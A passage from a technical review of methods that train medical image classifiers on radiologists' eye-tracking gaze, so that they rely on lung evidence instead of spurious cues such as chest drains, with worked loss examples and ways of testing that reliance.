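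The blob is a cone that falls linearly to zero at that radius. Its peak height is $0.7+0.3h$, where $h$ is the share of gaze samples inside the display area. If $h$ is 0.9, the cone is 0.97 high at the centre and about 0.49 high 85 pixels away. The method adds the cones, caps the total at 1, blurs the result twice and rescales it to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the X-ray by this mask darkens the parts that the reader did not look at.

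The limits remove much of the information about time, so the mask mainly records whether someone looked at a place, not for how long. In GazeVaLM the average fixation lasted 274 milliseconds, and a ceiling of 300 milliseconds treats all longer fixations the same. Every cone is also at least 0.7 high, so two fixations on the same spot are enough to reach the cap.

Pupil size is a doubtful addition. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues warn that changes in screen brightness may affect them more than psychological causes do. At 300 milliseconds, widening the pupil from 3 mm to 4 mm increases the blob's area by 47%. A darker X-ray could therefore get larger blobs for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

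### One reader or several

A single reader's map leaves out places that other readers would check. In GazeRIB, eight readers viewed the same 80 X-rays. One reader's mask covered 20.6% of the image on average, and pooling all eight readers raised coverage to 45.1%. The overlap between two readers' masks, measured as the area they shared divided by the area either covered, was 0.41. *Seeing through experts' eyes* found similarly moderate agreement, with correlations between radiologists' gaze of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

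Readers work at different speeds. In GazeVaLM, viewing times for diagnosis averaged 26.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 17 seconds between readers. Adding up raw durations therefore lets the slowest readers dominate the pooled map, so it is better to normalize each reader's map first. Kittisut and colleagues avoid averaging by using each reading as a separate training image. In their tests, gaze from several readers improved accuracy more than gaze from one.

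### One finding among many

A radiologist dictating a full report looks at the lungs, the heart, the bones and any tubes. A gaze map of the whole session mixes the evidence for every finding, so it is a poor target for a network that detects only pneumothorax. The simplest solution is to ask the radiologist about only one finding. Saab and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, recording gaze on 1,170 X-rays.

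Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2022), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, used the timing of the dictation instead. Their software finds each sentence in the report that mentions a given finding. It keeps the fixations from 1.5 seconds before the sentence starts until the last mention of the finding in it, but none from before the previous sentence began. It then draws these fixations as one-degree blobs on a map, discards values below 0.15 and shrinks the map to a 32 by 32 grid by taking the maximum in each cell.

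The low cut-off produces large targets. A blob with a height of 1 stays above 0.15 out to 1.9 degrees from its center, so one fixation becomes a disc with about 20 times the area of the nodule in the worked example.

The team chose the 1.5 seconds by comparing the maps with ellipses that radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. Even the best setting gave an overlap score of only 0.233, which for two regions of equal size means sharing 38% of their area.

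These rough maps were still useful. A network trained on them located findings with an average overlap of 0.256, against 0.194 with whole-report maps and 0.201 with no location supervision. But they did not help with pneumothorax, where the overlap was 0.103 with gaze and 0.114 without. Only 48 of the training X-rays with gaze data showed a pneumothorax, so this result is weak evidence either way.

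Timing also can't separate findings that share a sentence. If a radiologist says "chest drain in place with a small remaining pneumothorax", the map for pneumothorax will probably include the drain.

### Centre bias

People tend to look at the middle of a picture whatever it shows, a tendency called centre bias. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, measured its strength with webcam recordings of people viewing news images. A map's score was the chance that it ranked a place where someone looked above a random place. A map that marked only the centre scored 0.715, and the best of six computer models scored 0.692. Sirotkina then drew the comparison places from gaze on other images, which cancels out centre bias. The centre map's score fell to 0.502, almost the same as guessing, and the best model scored 0.543.

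X-rays have a similar problem, partly because the anatomy is always in about the same place. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues aligned the chests in many X-rays and averaged the gaze maps. The average map correlated at 0.326 with the outlines of abnormalities on individual X-rays, compared with 0.380 for the gaze recorded on each X-ray. Most of the match therefore required no information about the particular patient.

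A network trained on such maps could simply learn to favor the middle of the image. It might then ignore a hospital's marker in the corner, but not a drain over the lung.

One way to correct a gaze map is to subtract the average map of other, similar images and set negative values to zero. Suppose the area over the heart gets 6% of the gaze on one X-ray and 5% on the average X-ray, while the top of the left lung gets 3% on that X-ray and 0.5% on the average. The heart has the higher value on the raw map, but after subtraction the lung has 2.5 and the heart has 1. Dividing by the average instead sharpens the contrast, to 6 for the lung and 1.2 for the heart, but it also magnifies errors where people rarely look. Both corrections can remove real evidence when a disease usually shows up in the middle of the image, as an enlarged heart does.

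### Substitutes for an eye tracker

Webcams can record thousands of people at home. Sirotkina used them with 2,993 American adults. Webcams locate gaze only coarsely, so they may be accurate enough for a large object in a photograph but probably not for a small nodule. They can also lose detail about timing. Sirotkina's webcam data give the time from the start of one fixation to the start of the next, which includes the eye movement between them.

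Mouse tracking needs no camera. The viewer typically sees a blurred image and moves the cursor to reveal details. This records where people choose to look closely, but it loses quick glances and the natural timing of eye movements. The blur also hides things people would normally notice in their peripheral vision. Clicks lose even more because they record only the places someone decides to mark.

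A model can also predict gaze from the image alone, which takes almost no effort per image. In Sirotkina's test, deep networks achieved at least 70% of the improvement over the centre map that the gaze of 256 real viewers gave. But these networks do not predict how long people look, and predicting gaze well on news images doesn't mean they will predict it well for diagnosis.

*Modeling radiologists' cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin* describes a model trained to predict radiologists' gaze. The model limits each search to 50 fixations, fewer than the average of 75.5 for diagnosis in GazeVaLM. A more basic limitation is that predicted gaze contains no new human judgement about the image. If radiologists often look at drains, a model that imitates them well will mark drains too.

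### Public datasets

The table lists some of the main public sets of gaze recorded during a task.

| Dataset | Material | Viewers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGD-CXR (Karargyris and colleagues) | 1,083 chest X-rays | 1 radiologist | Dictate a report |
| REFLACX (Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues) | 2,616 chest X-rays | 5 radiologists | Dictate a report |
| GazeVaLM (Wong and colleagues) | 60 chest X-rays, half AI-generated | 16 radiologists | Diagnose; separately, judge real or fake |
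| GazeXPErT (Wu and colleagues) | 346 whole-body PET/CT scans | 13 readers, two per scan | Find and mark tumors |
| GABRIL (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | 1,160 minutes of 15 Atari games; 71 minutes of simulated driving | Expert players and drivers | Play or drive |

A dataset may have fewer usable images than advertised. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* could use only 1,017 of the EGD-CXR images because of mismatched files.

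PET/CT scans combine a map of how fast tissue uses sugar with a detailed picture of the anatomy. Readers of these scans in the GazeXPErT dataset spent less than 8% of their time looking at tumors, so a gaze map of the whole session mostly shows where they searched. The dataset also records each key press that selects, accepts or rejects a possible tumor, which lets researchers keep only the gaze just before a decision. Even so, only 6% of the last gaze points before a selection fell on the tumor. A model trained to correct these points raised this to 18%.

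None of these datasets is ready to use for studying the drain problem. In the main phase of REFLACX, radiologists marked 45% of the 2,507 X-rays as showing support devices, a category that includes tubes, but they were instructed not to outline the devices. Only 67 of the 2,507 X-rays show a pneumothorax. A researcher measuring how much gaze lands on drains would have to outline the drains first and would have few relevant cases.

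### Privacy

Gaze recordings can reveal things about the viewer that are unrelated to the task, and removing patients' names from X-rays does not protect the viewer's privacy. Sirotkina found that Black viewers' fixations lasted 12% longer on average than White viewers'. On images about four political topics, fixations lasted 20% longer for viewers with Republican-leaning positions than for those with Democratic-leaning ones. These are differences between group averages, so they don't show that a recording identifies anyone's race or politics. For a radiologist, a more immediate risk may be that the recording permanently documents that they looked directly at a tumor and missed it.

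Audio makes it easier to identify the radiologist. Karargyris and colleagues released the original audio of their single radiologist's dictation, while the REFLACX team used a computer-generated voice in their demonstration video to protect anonymity. Publishing only finished gaze maps, without raw traces, pupil sizes or sound, would reveal much less. But other researchers could not change the blob width, remove a bad fixation or work out which part of the gaze belonged to which finding.

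## Ways of building gaze into training

Most methods that train on gaze add a second term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{gaze}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the diagnosis or action. The second measures how far the network departs from the person's gaze, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. Images without gaze contribute only to the first term, so a project can record gaze for just part of its archive. Once trained, the network needs no gaze data. Other methods use gaze to alter the image or the network's internal features, or feed it in as an extra input. Some of these also need gaze for every new image.

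### Predicting gaze as a side task

The mildest approach asks the network to predict something about the gaze as well as the label. In the version that Saab and colleagues call Gaze-MTL (for multi-task learning), the network turns image $x_i$ into a list of features $f_\theta(x_i)$. Separate output layers, called heads, use those features to predict the label $y_i$ and each of $m$ gaze statistics $h_{ij}$, such as the total viewing time:

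$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_0\big(A_0f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\ell_j\big(A_jf_\theta(x_i),h_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_0$ is the diagnosis head, the other $A_j$ are the gaze heads, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of each side task. After training, only the diagnosis head is used.

The side task could reduce reliance on a drain because its head shares features with the diagnosis head. If radiologists linger on the edge of a collapsed lung, the side task encourages the network to represent that edge even when the drain already predicts the label. But the diagnosis head doesn't have to use it. The drain may even help with the side task, since radiologists probably spend longer on an X-ray when they have to check a tube. The side task would then strengthen the drain features.

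Whether predicting gaze helps as a side task depends on which gaze statistic the network predicts. On brain MRI scans, predicting the longest time spent on any one neighborhood of the image raised the AUROC for the diagnosis by 2.4 points, while predicting total viewing time lowered it by 4.9. Saab and colleagues suggest a quick way to compare statistics, which is to train a network on each one alone and then refit only the last layer for the diagnosis. The statistic that did best on this test was also the most helpful side task on two of their three datasets.

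A side task can also include location. For example, Karargyris and colleagues trained a network to predict the gaze map while it diagnosed the X-ray. The same problem remains, however, because the diagnosis head can still use other features.

### Matching the network's map to the gaze map

A more direct approach compares the gaze map with an attribution map. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Follow My Eye*, did this for a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. They use the class activation map, which has a useful relation to the network's score for class $c$:

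$$A^c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),\qquad S^c=\frac{1}{XY}\sum_{x,y}A^c(x,y).$$

The strength of feature $k$ at one cell of the last layer's grid is $f_k(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is that feature's weight for the class. The score $S^c$ is the average of the map over all $XY$ cells, so each cell contributes its map value divided by $XY$. If training lowers the map's value at the drain, that cell contributes less to the diagnosis.

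The simplest penalty is the squared difference between this map and the gaze map $G$, summed over the grid. Because gaze is noisy, Wang and colleagues use a softer version:

$$L_{ac}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{XY}\sum_{x,y}\big(A(x,y)-G(x,y)\big)^2+\log\sigma.$$

Training also adjusts $\sigma$. If $m$ is the mean squared difference, the loss is smallest when $\sigma^2=m$, which gives the difference a weight of $1/(2m)$. The gaze therefore counts for less when the network can't match it well. But a single $\sigma$ covers the whole dataset, so the method can't give one distracted reading less weight than the others.

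The paper says the loss becomes the plain squared error at $\sigma=0$, but the formula is undefined there. Fixing $\sigma$ at 1 gives half the mean squared error. Another problem is that the paper uses the map for the class the network predicts. If the network wrongly predicts "healthy", the loss trains it to find evidence of health where the radiologist saw disease. Using the map for the correct label avoids this.

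For games and driving, Banayeeanzade and colleagues also use a squared difference:

$$L_{GP}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of images with gaze and $M$ the number of values in each gaze map. The encoder $\psi$ and the gaze predictor $\phi$ are the ones described earlier. After averaging the features' absolute strengths at each cell, $\phi$ applies a softmax, which turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

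As defined, the two maps can't match exactly, because each gaze map has a peak of 1 while the network's shares of activation add up to 1 over the whole grid. The closest match puts all the activation near the peak of the gaze and none on places the person looked at only briefly. A more serious limitation is that the network's map leaves out the weights that connect features to the output, so it shows where the network is active but not necessarily what it uses.

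### Penalizing a network for ignoring what people look at

People use evidence that they don't look at directly, so a network that copies gaze exactly may miss useful evidence. Saran and colleagues compared human gaze in six Atari games with the attention of programs that had learned to play by trial and error. Human gaze in Breakout, for instance, was much closer to the attention of the Breakout program (a divergence of 2.09) than to that of programs trained on the other games (3.80 to 11.13). But the Breakout program also attended to places that people didn't look at. Saran and colleagues therefore wanted a loss that would penalize a network for ignoring a viewed region but not for using an unviewed one.

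Their coverage-based gaze loss, CGL, collapses the last convolutional layer into one map, applies a softmax to get shares $f'_{i}$, and compares them with the gaze shares $g_{i}$:

$$\mathrm{CGL}=\sum_{i}g_{i}\log\frac{g_{i}+\epsilon}{f'_{i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of shares approximates another. A cell with no gaze adds nothing to the sum, and Saran and colleagues conclude that unviewed regions do not affect the loss.

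The loss discourages activation where there was no gaze, because the softmax makes the cells share a fixed total. Activation on an unviewed drain leaves less for the lung. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the slope of the loss with respect to a cell's value before the softmax is $f'_i-g_i$. If the drain has 60% of the activation and no gaze, the slope is 0.6, so training lowers the drain's activation.

The loss still penalizes neglecting viewed places more than using unviewed ones. A network that puts half its activation on unviewed places, and spreads the rest in proportion to the gaze, has a loss of 0.69. If two places each get half the gaze and the network gives one of them only 1% of its activation and the other 99%, the loss is 1.61. The competition between places for activation helps with the drain problem, because a purely one-sided loss would not penalize a network that used both the lung and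 the drain.

### Penalizing sensitivity outside the marked region

The opposite rule lets a network ignore places that people looked at but discourages it from using anywhere else. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, apply it to input gradients. An input gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Their penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2,$$

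where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues shrink gradients in irrelevant places instead of enlarging them in relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It may properly be small when the network is confident.

One test of the penalty used tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule unless the corners were marked as irrelevant. Switching it to the top-row rule took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. Including marked pictures in every batch is therefore useful when only a small part of an archive has gaze data.

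Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, use a similar penalty for photographs:

$$L_{sal}=\big\lVert(1-c)\odot\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big\rVert^2.$$

The mask $c$ is 1 on the core feature and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask can also take values in between, so a gaze map scaled from 0 to 1 could replace it without a cut-off. (Their own masks came from the internal features of another network, which crowdworkers had judged to be core or spurious.)

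The two penalties behave differently once the network becomes confident. Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, the network gives that diagnosis a probability $p$, and the underlying score changes by $w$ per unit change in a pixel on the drain. The slope in the penalty from Ross and colleagues has size $|1-2p|\,w$, while the slope in the penalty from Singla and colleagues has size $(1-p)w$. At $p=0.99$ these are $0.98w$ and $0.01w$. The second penalty therefore almost disappears on images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly, which probably include many with a drain. The first penalty disappears at $p=0.5$ instead.

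Both penalties require a stronger assumption about gaze than the coverage loss does, because they treat unviewed areas as irrelevant, even though some of those areas contain evidence.

### The same X-ray under three losses

An X-ray can be divided into the lung edge, the drain and the background. If the radiologist's gaze is split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 between them, while the network's activation is split 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the network relies too much on the drain.

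The squared difference is $(0.3-0.7)^2+(0.6-0.2)^2+(0.1-0.1)^2=0.32$. Half comes from too little activation on the lung edge and half from too much on the drain.

The coverage loss is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.3)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.1)=0.37$. The drain's term is negative, but training still moves activation from the drain to the lung edge because of the softmax.

For the gradient penalty, we assume that the sizes of the input gradients are also 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, although in a real network they would differ from the activations. We also need a cut-off to decide which regions count as viewed. At 0.5, only the lung edge counts, and the penalty is $0.6^2+0.1^2=0.37$, of which 0.36 comes from the drain.

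Now suppose the radiologist looked mostly at the drain, so that the gaze is split 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Loss | Gaze mostly on the lung edge | Gaze mostly on the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.32; raises the lung edge and lowers the drain | 0.02; lowers the lung edge and raises the drain |
| Coverage loss | 0.37; raises the lung edge and lowers the drain | 0.03; lowers the lung edge and raises the drain |
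| Gradient penalty, cut-off 0.5 | 0.37; lowers the drain and background | 0.10; lowers the lung edge and background |
| Gradient penalty, cut-off 0.15 | 0.01; lowers the background | 0.01; lowers the background |

When the gaze falls on the drain, the first two losses are close to zero, which would look like success in a training log, but they push the network slightly further towards using the drain. The gradient penalty with the strict cut-off is worse in one respect, because it penalizes the network for using the lung at all. The lenient cut-off treats both the lung edge and the drain as viewed, so it is harmless but gives no protection.

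Even good gaze doesn't remove the drain completely. The squared difference and the coverage loss both reach zero when the drain's share is 0.2, because their target is the radiologist's gaze, which included the drain.

### Why a matched map may not change the diagnosis

The example assumes that a region's activation shows how much the network uses that region. This can fail in several ways.

The simplest way for a network to match a gaze map without changing its diagnoses is to rescale its features. Suppose the gaze map has values of 0.7 at the lung edge and 0.2 at the drain, but the network's features respond to them with strengths of 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying the lung feature by 7/3 and dividing the drain feature by 3 makes the activations match the map exactly. Every diagnosis stays the same if the lung feature's outgoing weight is divided by 7/3 and the drain feature's is tripled. Losses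 on raw activations, such as those of Banayeeanzade and colleagues and Saran and colleagues, can't detect this change. The network's reliance on the drain still shows in the class activation map, which multiplies each feature by its weight.

But the class activation map can mislead, because a cell in a deep layer carries information from well outside its own square. Take a network with five stages, each consisting of two 3-by-3 convolutions followed by a step that halves the resolution. For a 224-pixel image, the final grid is 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. But the cell receives input from a square 156 pixels wide, with 24 times the area. In deeper networks, this input area is even larger, and in a transformer, every patch of the image can exchange information with every other patch in each layer. A cell over the lung edge can therefore carry information about a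 nearby drain. The map then highlights the lung, matching the gaze map, while the diagnosis still depends on the drain.

Researchers have produced such mismatches on purpose. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned standard image classifiers with a penalty on their attribution maps. This changed the maps radically with little loss of accuracy. The effect carried over to new images and to types of map that the penalty had not targeted. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a manipulated model can reproduce an arbitrary target map while its class probabilities stay the same for all data points.

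Gaze matching combines a loss for the label with a penalty on the map, as Heo and colleagues did. They wanted to preserve the network's predictions, while people who train on gaze hope to change them. Ordinary training may well produce a network that relies on the lung, especially if the lung is easy to learn from. But the loss doesn't require this, so a better-looking map is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the drain.

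Input gradients avoid the problem with deep cells because they trace the output back to the pixels. They can still mislead, as Heo and colleagues found when they manipulated gradient maps too. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a drain detector that is already fully on may not respond to one, even though removing the whole drain could reverse the diagnosis.

### Comparing outputs on blurred images

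Biswas and colleagues avoid attribution maps during training by changing the image and measuring what happens to the output. They make two copies of each driving image. One copy, $x^+$, is blurred everywhere except where the driver looked, and the other, $x^-$, is blurred only where the driver looked. With $x_a$ as the original image and $\phi$ as the network's output, the loss is

$$L_t=\max\big(\lVert\phi(x_a)-\phi(x^+)\rVert^2-\lVert\phi(x_a)-\phi(x^-)\rVert^2+\alpha,\;0\big).$$

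Blurring places the driver didn't look at should change the network's output less than blurring places the driver did look at, by at least the margin $\alpha$. One passage in the paper mixes up the "viewed" and "unviewed" labels, and an implementation that swapped them would train the network to ignore whatever the driver looked at.

In the X-ray example, suppose the radiologist looked mainly at the lung edge, so the drain counts as unviewed. Blurring the drain and background changes the output by 0.6, blurring the lung edge changes it by 0.3, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is $0.36-0.09+0.2=0.47$. To reduce it, the network has to respond more to the lung edge or less to the drain and background. The loss depends only on how the output responds, so it doesn't matter which internal cell stores the drain information.

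However, the loss only compares the two changes, so it can reach zero while the drain still affects the prediction. If the changes become 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives $0.25-0.49+0.2=-0.04$, which counts as zero, and the loss no longer reduces the network's reliance on the drain. Blur also affects features unequally. It may erase the thin edge of a collapsed lung but leave a thick, bright drain recognizable, in which case the loss underestimates how much the network relies on the drain. The method also slows training because each image has to go through the network three times.

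### Hiding what people did not look at

Masking removes unviewed parts of an image before the network can use them. Ma and colleagues do this in EG-ViT, a vision transformer. This type of network splits an image into square patches and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. EG-ViT divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, keeps the 49 that received the most gaze, and multiplies the starting features of the others by zero.

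Information about a drain in an unviewed patch therefore does not reach most of the network. But to avoid losing useful background, Ma and colleagues add the original features of every patch back in just before the last layer. Those features are only a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, which limits what one remaining layer can learn from them, though it may still learn to detect something as simple as a bright tube or a hospital's metal marker.

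Masking causes two further problems. First, if the training images have masks and the test images don't, the network is tested on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. If the test images have masks too, someone has to record or predict gaze for each new patient. Second, the mask itself may introduce a new spurious feature. Saab and colleagues showed that summary statistics of gaze can separate diseased from healthy images, so the network may be able to infer what the radiologist found from the arrangement of the visible patches.

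Kittisut and colleagues deal with the change in images by training in two stages. They first train the whole network on X-rays with the unviewed areas blacked out. They then freeze everything except the final classifier and refit that on ordinary X-rays, so the finished network needs no gaze data. The second stage is a weak defense against the drain problem, because drains are visible again and still predict the label. A network pretrained on many other images probably has features that respond to tubes, and gaze from the study's 80 X-rays is unlikely to erase them. Refitting the classifier on images in which drains aren't correlated with the disease would be safer.

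Singla and colleagues added random noise, instead of black areas, outside the core feature during training, which made the rest of the image less reliable as evidence. The networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean images. Leaving the noise out of a random half of the batches gave a better compromise, and combining noise with the gradient penalty worked better than either alone.

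A gentler method varies dropout, a standard technique that sets random features to zero during training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, make a feature more likely to survive where a driver looked. If the gaze map $G$ runs from 0 to 1 and the highest dropout probability is 0.7, the probability of keeping a feature is

$$K=0.3+0.7\,G.$$

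Scaling the gaze in the X-ray example to a peak of 1 gives keep probabilities of 1 for the lung edge, 0.5 for the drain and 0.4 for the background. The drain becomes an unreliable clue, but it still reaches the network half the time, and the network can compensate with larger weights. At test time, Chen and colleagues multiply the features by $K$ instead of dropping them at random, so every new image needs a gaze map. They train a second network to predict this map, and it may highlight drains too.

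### Giving the network the scan path

Gaze maps discard the order in which a person looked at things. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) keeps this order by turning each fixation into a token, the list of numbers that a transformer uses as its basic unit. Each token is the sum of three parts, which encode the fixation's starting time, duration and position. The X-ray's patches then draw information from these tokens through attention. In a second version, the fixation tokens also draw information from the patches.

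This makes gaze an input, so the network needs a radiologist's scan path for every new X-ray. It also does little to discourage spurious features, because no term in the loss penalizes the network for using the drain as well as the gaze.

The scan path can also reveal the radiologist's conclusion. When Beckmann and Risse trained a model on gaze alone, it chose correctly among three roughly equal classes 60% of the time, against 33% for guessing. On the pneumothorax dataset, the gaze-only model always predicted the more common class. But the gaze statistics that Saab and colleagues used did help separate the classes in that dataset, so the model's failure doesn't show that the gaze was uninformative. A network given the scan path may partly copy the radiologist's diagnosis, including any reliance on the drain.

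If a transformer's attention is aligned with gaze during training, the test images need no gaze, but the problems with matched maps return. Beckmann and Risse describe a method by Koorathota and colleagues that aligns attention this way for driving decisions, using an extra loss on the attention.

### How strong to make the gaze loss

If the weight on the gaze term is too small, it changes nothing, and if it is too large, the network follows gaze at the expense of its main task. The right value varies widely, even within one method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose $\lambda=10$ for Atari games and $\lambda=0.0001$ for driving. Saran and colleagues tried seven to nine weights for each learning algorithm and list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation. Ross and colleagues suggest starting with a weight that makes the two parts of the loss similar in size, which was 1,000 for most of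 their experiments.

The usual way to tune a weight is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out images. If those images are X-rays from the same archive as the training images, a network that uses chest drains may score higher than one that has learned to ignore them, so this method may select a weight too small to stop the network from relying on drains. The held-out set should include enough untreated pneumothoraces, and enough drains in patients without a pneumothorax, that relying on drains lowers accuracy.

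### Choosing a method

Methods that add a gaze loss can work with little gaze data. Wang and colleagues recorded gaze for 100 images in training sets of 200 to 1,000. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got reasonable results in two Atari games with only 20% of their gaze data. Masking, by contrast, needs a gaze map for each image it masks.

The choice of method also depends on whether the spurious feature is known. If it is known to be a drain, for example, outlining the drains and penalizing gradients inside the outlines is more direct than recording gaze. If it is unknown, Ross and colleagues offer a method that needs no annotation. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train another network with a penalty on those pixels. Repeating this produces a series of networks that rely on different evidence, and an expert picks the most sensible one. A small set of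 gaze maps could help with that choice.

The recommendations below follow mainly from how the methods work, since few experiments have compared them directly.

| Situation | Method to try first | Gaze at test time? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze for a few images, convolutional network | Match the class activation map to gaze (Wang and colleagues) | No | Cells over the lung carry information about the drain |
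| Gaze for a few images, transformer | Gradient penalty, with some gaze images in every batch (Ross and colleagues) | No | It suppresses evidence that people use without looking at it |
| Gaze for nearly all images, convolutional network | Compare outputs on blurred images (Biswas and colleagues) | No | The drain stays recognizable after blurring |
| Gaze for nearly all images, transformer | Compare outputs on blurred images, or mask patches and then refit the classifier on images where drains don't predict the disease | No | The shape of the mask reveals the label |
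| Known spurious feature | Outline it and penalize gradients there, with or without gaze | No | The network switches to another spurious feature |
| Unknown spurious feature | Compare outputs on blurred images, or train a series of networks and use gaze to choose among them | No | People look at the spurious feature too |
| Gaze available for every new image | Gaze-modulated dropout (Chen and colleagues) or scan-path input (Beckmann and Risse) | Yes | The network copies the reader's conclusion |

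## Testing whether reliance on the spurious feature has fallen

Overall test accuracy can't show whether a network relies on the drain, because the presence or absence of a drain matches the diagnosis in most images from the same archive. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test X-rays, it might match in 800 and not in the other 200. In the 800, patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and the others don't.

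| | Drain agrees (800 images) | Drain disagrees (200 images) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 87.0% |
| Model B | 91% | 75% | 87.8% |

The overall scores are almost the same, but A's accuracy falls by 40 points when the drain is misleading and B's falls by only 16. The overall score also depends on the mix of images. If the drain agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the test set, A would score 93.0% and B 90.2%. A scores higher whenever the drain agrees in more than 83% of images, so choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the one that relies more on drains.

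Better tests, from weakest to strongest, are attribution maps, accuracy at another hospital, worst-group accuracy, accuracy on a shifted test set, and the change in the model's prediction when the drain is added to or removed from the same image.

### Attribution maps

Attribution maps are quick to make, but they can mislead even when the network has had no training on gaze.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each contaminated training set, the images of one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the contaminated class. They called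 a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10%.

They then compared maps from four attribution methods, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious networks' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal networks' maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though those networks ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network uses it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

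Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem to someone who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only images without one. For three of the four methods, maps from spurious and normal networks differed quite a lot on clean hand X-rays (similarity 0.35 to 0.39), but someone would need a normal network for comparison to notice this.

In a more direct user study, they asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. For the classifier that relied on a spurious feature, the median rating was 3 among people who saw attribution maps and 4 among people who saw only predictions. Warning participants about possible spurious cues changed neither median. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and seen scores for how much the classifier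 depended on named concepts.

Attribution maps can still suggest what to test. If a map highlights the drain, the next step is to remove the drain from the image and see whether the model's diagnosis changes.

### Accuracy at another hospital

A second hospital has different scanners, patients and practices, so testing a model there covers many changes at once, including ones nobody thought of. For example, the metal token from the first section would not help the model make predictions there.

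But the second hospital probably treats pneumothorax with drains too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on the NIH's CXR14. On a mixture of treated and untreated cases, the AUROC fell from 0.81 on CheXpert to 0.74 on the NIH images. The NIH score was 0.81 for cases with drains and 0.66 for cases without, a gap about twice as large as on CheXpert. If gaze training raised the average on the NIH images, the network might be reading lungs better, handling a new scanner better, or even detecting drains better.

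### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. In a slightly simplified version of the definition that Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use, it is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(f)=\min_{a,y}\;P\big(f(x)=y\mid a,y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $a$ records whether the image has a drain. This gives four groups. Suppose that the 200 images where the drain disagrees include 150 untreated pneumothoraces and 50 patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. If Model A is right on 90 of the 150 and 20 of the 50, its accuracy is 60% and 40% in these groups, and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. With only 50 images in the group, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

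Some groups may be harder for reasons unrelated to drains, so comparing two networks on the same group is more informative than comparing one network across groups.

Calculating an AUROC within each group can hide reliance on the spurious feature. For example, a network might add a fixed bonus to its pneumothorax score whenever it detects a drain. All patients with drains get the same bonus, so it doesn't affect their ranking or the AUROC within that group. But if the hospital uses one cut-off for everybody, patients with an untreated pneumothorax may fall below it because they don't get the bonus. Measuring each group's accuracy at a fixed cut-off would reveal this.

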